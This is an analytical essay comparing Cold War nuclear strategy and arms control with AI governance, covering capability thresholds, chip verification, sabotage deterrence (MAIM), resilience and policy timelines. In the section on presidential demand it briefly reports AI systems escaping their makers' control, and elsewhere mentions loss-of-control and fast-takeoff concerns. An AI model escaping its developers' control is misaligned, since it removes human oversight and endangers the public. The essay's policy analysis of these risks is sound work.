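Researchers were comparing AI with nuclear weapons before most of these officials took their jobs. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral fellow at the University of Copenhagen, drew three lessons from nuclear history. Norms that governments build into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon. Organized groups of experts can help bring about arms control, an idea he took from Adler's work on epistemic communities. And many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents," in which small faults in a complicated system combine in ways nobody foresaw. He therefore thought promises of "meaningful human control" over these systems were largely inadequate.

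The last two lessons are in some tension. Experts might persuade governments to require that a person approve every attack, but the rule would do little good if a faulty system misled that person. Kahn had a similar worry that geese on a radar screen could be mistaken for an attack. The nuclear strategists' answer was to build forces that did not have to be launched immediately, so that people had time to find the mistake.

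Maas was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and he thanked Jade Leung, who later joined the British institute, for comments on the paper. So at least one researcher knew about the nuclear precedent before entering government, though this doesn't show that she was following it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what failed, and to make ambitious proposals respectable. The Baruch plan serves the last two purposes. Researchers can learn from its failure, which came partly because the Soviet Union thought it would lock in an American lead, and can cite it as a case in which great powers discussed giving up control of a weapon. Hatz's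 defense of the analogy is reasonable, but her selection of works favors it. She left out works that did not study a nuclear case closely or recommend anything for AI, which probably excluded some critics.

Some arms controllers also want to revive the early meetings. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, hope for something like the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. They concede that AI fits poorly with treaties that limit things governments can define and monitor. The organizers' seven principles are still very general. "AI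 must protect human survival" doesn't specify what a government should build or stop building, which is mostly what Schelling's 1960 essay was about.

### Objections to the analogy

A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the differences matter more than the similarities, because tens of firms and countries are developing AI. It recommends norms of responsible behavior over attempts to lock the technology down. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that anyone can copy technical knowledge and trained models, while a bomb requires scarce material. It also argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous, because a slightly better system gives a slightly larger advantage, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't.

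These are good objections to treating AI models like plutonium. They are weaker against the ideas of 1961, because the strategists took it as given that Washington and Moscow both had the bomb. The strategists also thought about matters of degree, such as how many missiles would survive an attack and how certain a government could be of that.

In a broader rejection, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and treaties can cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over industrial inputs. (The analysts disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim and that they edited it.) But arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense never required counting weapons, and the hot line put no cap on them. The institute's point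 about China is stronger. It thinks China is behind in the most advanced models and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Schelling's answer to measures that favored one side was to combine several of them.

### Six points of comparison

| | Nuclear strategy, 1958–1963 | AI governance, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central concepts | Wide agreement that forces should survive an attack | Disagreement about which dangers to measure |
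| Secret or private data | Government held it and cleared some experts to see it | Companies hold most of it and share some by agreement |
| Who paid the experts | Mainly the Air Force at RAND; universities and foundations in Cambridge | Private donors, governments and AI companies |
| Demand from leaders | Strong under Kennedy and McNamara | Stronger in Britain than in the United States |
| Legal footing of the agency | ACDA had its own statute | The American center has no statute of its own |
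| Ownership | Governments owned the weapons | Private companies own the models |

The strategists disagreed about much, including counterforce and missile defense, but most thought it important to ask how much of a force would survive an attack. AI researchers have no comparable shared question. Shaw and colleagues describe a gap between people who fear human extinction or loss of control and people who ask whether AI could help a weak group build a bomb or start a pandemic. These two groups would want to test different things. Several writers in Hatz's review also point out that no AI disaster has produced a consensus on the danger as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

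Government officials have less access to the data they need than they did in 1961, while outside researchers have more. The Air Force's figures on bombers belonged to the government, so McNamara could order people to hand them over. An American official who wants to examine an unreleased model has to ask the company that developed it. Shaw and his co-authors think developers, governments and security experts each have only part of the relevant information and no standing forum in which to combine it. But anyone can test a model after its release, whereas a professor without a security clearance in 1961 had nothing comparable to examine.

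Money created conflicts of interest in both periods. The Air Force paid for studies of its own bombers, and the main private donor to AI governance had invested in Anthropic. That donor provides a small share of RAND's income. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $15 million in 2023, or about 4 percent of RAND's 2022 revenue, which Prasad and Schneider put at more than $350 million. The money could still matter much more to a single program. Publicly funded research also faced political pressure. In 1958, after an uproar over a RAND study of the historical conditions for surrender, the Senate voted 88 to 2 to bar federal money for studying an American surrender. The decision to drop Collin Burns for having worked at Anthropic reflected similar pressure.

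According to the Associated Press, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give more money and support to the government center that tests its models. This would have surprised the Whiz Kids, because General LeMay was unlikely to ask Congress to enlarge Enthoven's staff, which reviewed the Air Force's plans.

Kennedy wanted a test ban, and Goodby thinks there would have been no treaty in 1963 without Kennedy's personal intervention. President Trump has shown some demand for expertise by asking his science advisers for a report on AI risks. But he also asked companies for "tremendous self-policing," and by November his administration had not said how it would check that they complied. This could change quickly. He asked the companies for a pact after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, much as the missile crisis revived Khrushchev's interest in a test ban.

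A statute alone would not make the American center independent. Goodby also credits ACDA's influence to a president who protected its right to disagree and to leaders who resisted pressure from larger departments. He stresses that Congress, in creating ACDA, was bringing experts together for an indefinite period rather than appointing a "czar" for a single problem. The Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton looks more like the czar model, since Clayton has access to President Trump, but Trump can end the arrangement at any time.

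The most important difference is probably ownership. McNamara could decide which weapons to buy, but companies make most of the equivalent choices about AI. Some have shown unilateral restraint by restricting the release of powerful models, but they have many competitors. If each participant has a 95 percent chance of keeping to an informal limit, the chance that all of them do is about 90 percent with two participants and about 54 percent with twelve. The true figure could be lower because one company's defection would tempt the others.

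### Looking for an equivalent of second-strike capability

Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in it. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of what "AI stability" would be. For nuclear weapons, the shared idea of stability was based largely on second-strike capability.

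The ability of nuclear forces to survive a first strike had three useful properties. Analysts could estimate it, as those at RAND had done for the bombers. A government wanted it for its own protection, whatever it thought of arms control. And both sides could have more of it at once. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws a similar standard from past cases, arguing that limits on weapons succeed when they are both desirable and feasible.

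### Capability thresholds with safety cases

A capability threshold is a dangerous level of ability that a company or government names in advance, such as being able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. When tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold, the developer has to make a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptably low. This idea draws more on the regulation of nuclear reactors than on the control of nuclear missiles. Hatz describes a proposal to require AI developers, like reactor operators, to show that certain risks stay below limits set beforehand.

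A government has good reasons of its own to want this, because a model that helps criminals attack hospitals is a problem wherever the company is based. Rivals could also compare testing methods without sharing their models, but this cooperation would have limits. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complicated technologies took a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

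The main objection to the comparison is that the risk from AI is harder to measure. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines, thresholds that would trigger a drastic response. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. If a government banned AI systems from designing their successors without human involvement, a company could comply by having one employee approve each step without reading it. A ban on all use of AI in designing AI would outlaw a great deal of ordinary programming. Nuclear strategists were also uncertain how many missiles would survive an attack, but the surviving missiles were what deterred the enemy.

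Safety cases also do little to reassure a rival. A good one shows that a developer can control its model, but a foreign government might be most afraid of a powerful model under firm control. Some of the work in Hatz's review suggests that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### Verification of computing use

Training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies make. Governments might therefore agree to report their chips and large training runs, and let each other check. According to Hatz, Baker (2023) thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if governments develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues, who favor controls on computing, admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.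 They also note that once someone releases a trained model, hardware controls may no longer contain it.

A hypothetical example shows how complete the accounting would have to be. Suppose a country has a million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and inspectors can account for 95 percent of them. The 50,000 missing chips could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, in about 58 days.

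The most serious objection is that computing is an unreliable measure of ability. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it for much less than leading American models cost, and credited this partly to better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it.

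Verification is also less attractive to each country on its own than protecting its missiles was. A government would like to watch its rival's data centers but gains less from opening its own. It might still open them to prevent exaggerated fears, as Schelling thought Moscow should have done with its missiles. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and considers them fragile. A limit on computing without oversight would probably be more fragile than most of these, since a secret training run is harder to notice from outside than a bomb exploding in the air.

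### Deterrence by sabotage

The third candidate borrows directly from nuclear strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They expect that if one country came close to building it first, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack if possible and by missile if necessary, because that country could otherwise dominate them. They argue that if every government expects this, none will try to build superintelligence alone. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to communicate, watch one another's projects, and build data centers far from cities.

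*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), finds some merit in the proposal because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down rather than speed them up, as a race would. However, it doubts that deterrence could stop progress permanently.

The main published objection is that governments cannot observe their rivals' AI work well enough to do this safely. In an example from the AI Frontiers critique, American officials see China stockpiling chips and order an attack, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough because it came from a new algorithm or because the work was spread over many laboratories.

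Schelling's reasoning shows why such mistakes would be likely. The earlier formula for a first strike also applies to sabotage if *a* is the harm sabotage would bring, mainly through retaliation, and *b* is the harm of letting a rival reach superintelligence first. If *a* is 20, *b* is 100 and sabotage is certain to work, sabotage looks sensible once the chance that the rival is about to succeed exceeds 20 percent. If leaders believe that losing the race would mean permanent subjection and set *b* at 1,000, the threshold falls to 2 percent, and a large order of chips might be enough to set off an attack.

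In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics by arguing that intelligence agencies need little prompting to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare to disrupt them, because that is already their job. They also reject RAND analysts' charge that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive," and regard sabotage in these circumstances as self-defense. Their point about intelligence agencies is a good reason to expect governments to watch each other, but not to expect them to interpret what they see correctly.

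A deeper difference from nuclear deterrence is that MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, whereas missiles became less dangerous to the peace when their owners protected them. In Wohlstetter's terms, the projects would be more like bombers parked in the open than like submarines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other private groups, yet weak enough for foreign governments to observe and sabotage the work. Few governments would want their own data centers left that exposed. If they protected the centers against hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable.

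Some RAND analysts have returned to the idea of surviving an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and measures to reassure the other side.

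Resilience would lower *b*. If the harm from coming second falls from 100 to 40 and *a* is still 20, the threshold for sabotage rises from 20 to 50 percent. A government also has its own reasons to want resilience. RAND argued in July 2026 that even a modest advantage in it could help a country that loses the sprint to pull ahead later. Of the ideas proposed so far, resilience is the closest to a second-strike capability. But nobody has a measure of it as simple as the share of missiles that would survive a first strike, and a program to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons might look to the enemy like preparation for an attack.

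### How much time is there?

Nuclear weapons changed slowly enough for each side to respond to the other's advances. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* asks readers to imagine that the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Both governments would have been tempted to strike first. In reality, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned about intercontinental missiles in 1954, and the Soviet Union still had only a handful in 1961.

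For the ten nuclear ideas traced earlier, the median delay between publication and a firm decision was two years. In less time than that, the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that AI models could complete in the British institute's tests grew about fivefold. A policy designed for the models of early 2024 could therefore have been badly out of date by the time it took effect.

Treaty diplomacy is slower still. Review conferences for the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty normally meet every five years. The 2026 conference ended without a consensus document, and Shaw and colleagues note that the negotiators had already removed every reference to AI from the draft.

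The AI debate moves faster than the nuclear debate did in the 1950s, partly because much of it is public. Wohlstetter's work on vulnerable bombers stayed secret for years before he published "The Delicate Balance of Terror." Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed MAIM in early 2025, critics had published detailed objections by August, and RAND had offered an alternative by April 2026. Policies can also come and go quickly. Biden's reporting rule for large training runs, for example, lasted less than fifteen months.

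AI researchers also have the advantage of being able to test their ideas. Nobody could run an experiment to see whether Schelling was right about nuclear war. But testers can attack successive AI models and measure the result, as the British institute did with safeguards against biological misuse. Failures in real use also provide evidence, if companies report them.

But a test result describes one model, and the next model may behave differently. Outsiders also cannot learn from the American center's tests while the center keeps the results private. Hatz suggests that the most useful nuclear comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

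How much this learning helps depends on whether AI progress stays gradual. AI Frontiers raises the possibility of a "fast takeoff," in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or even minutes. Governments would then have to rely on whatever they had arranged beforehand, as Schelling expected they would in a nuclear crisis.
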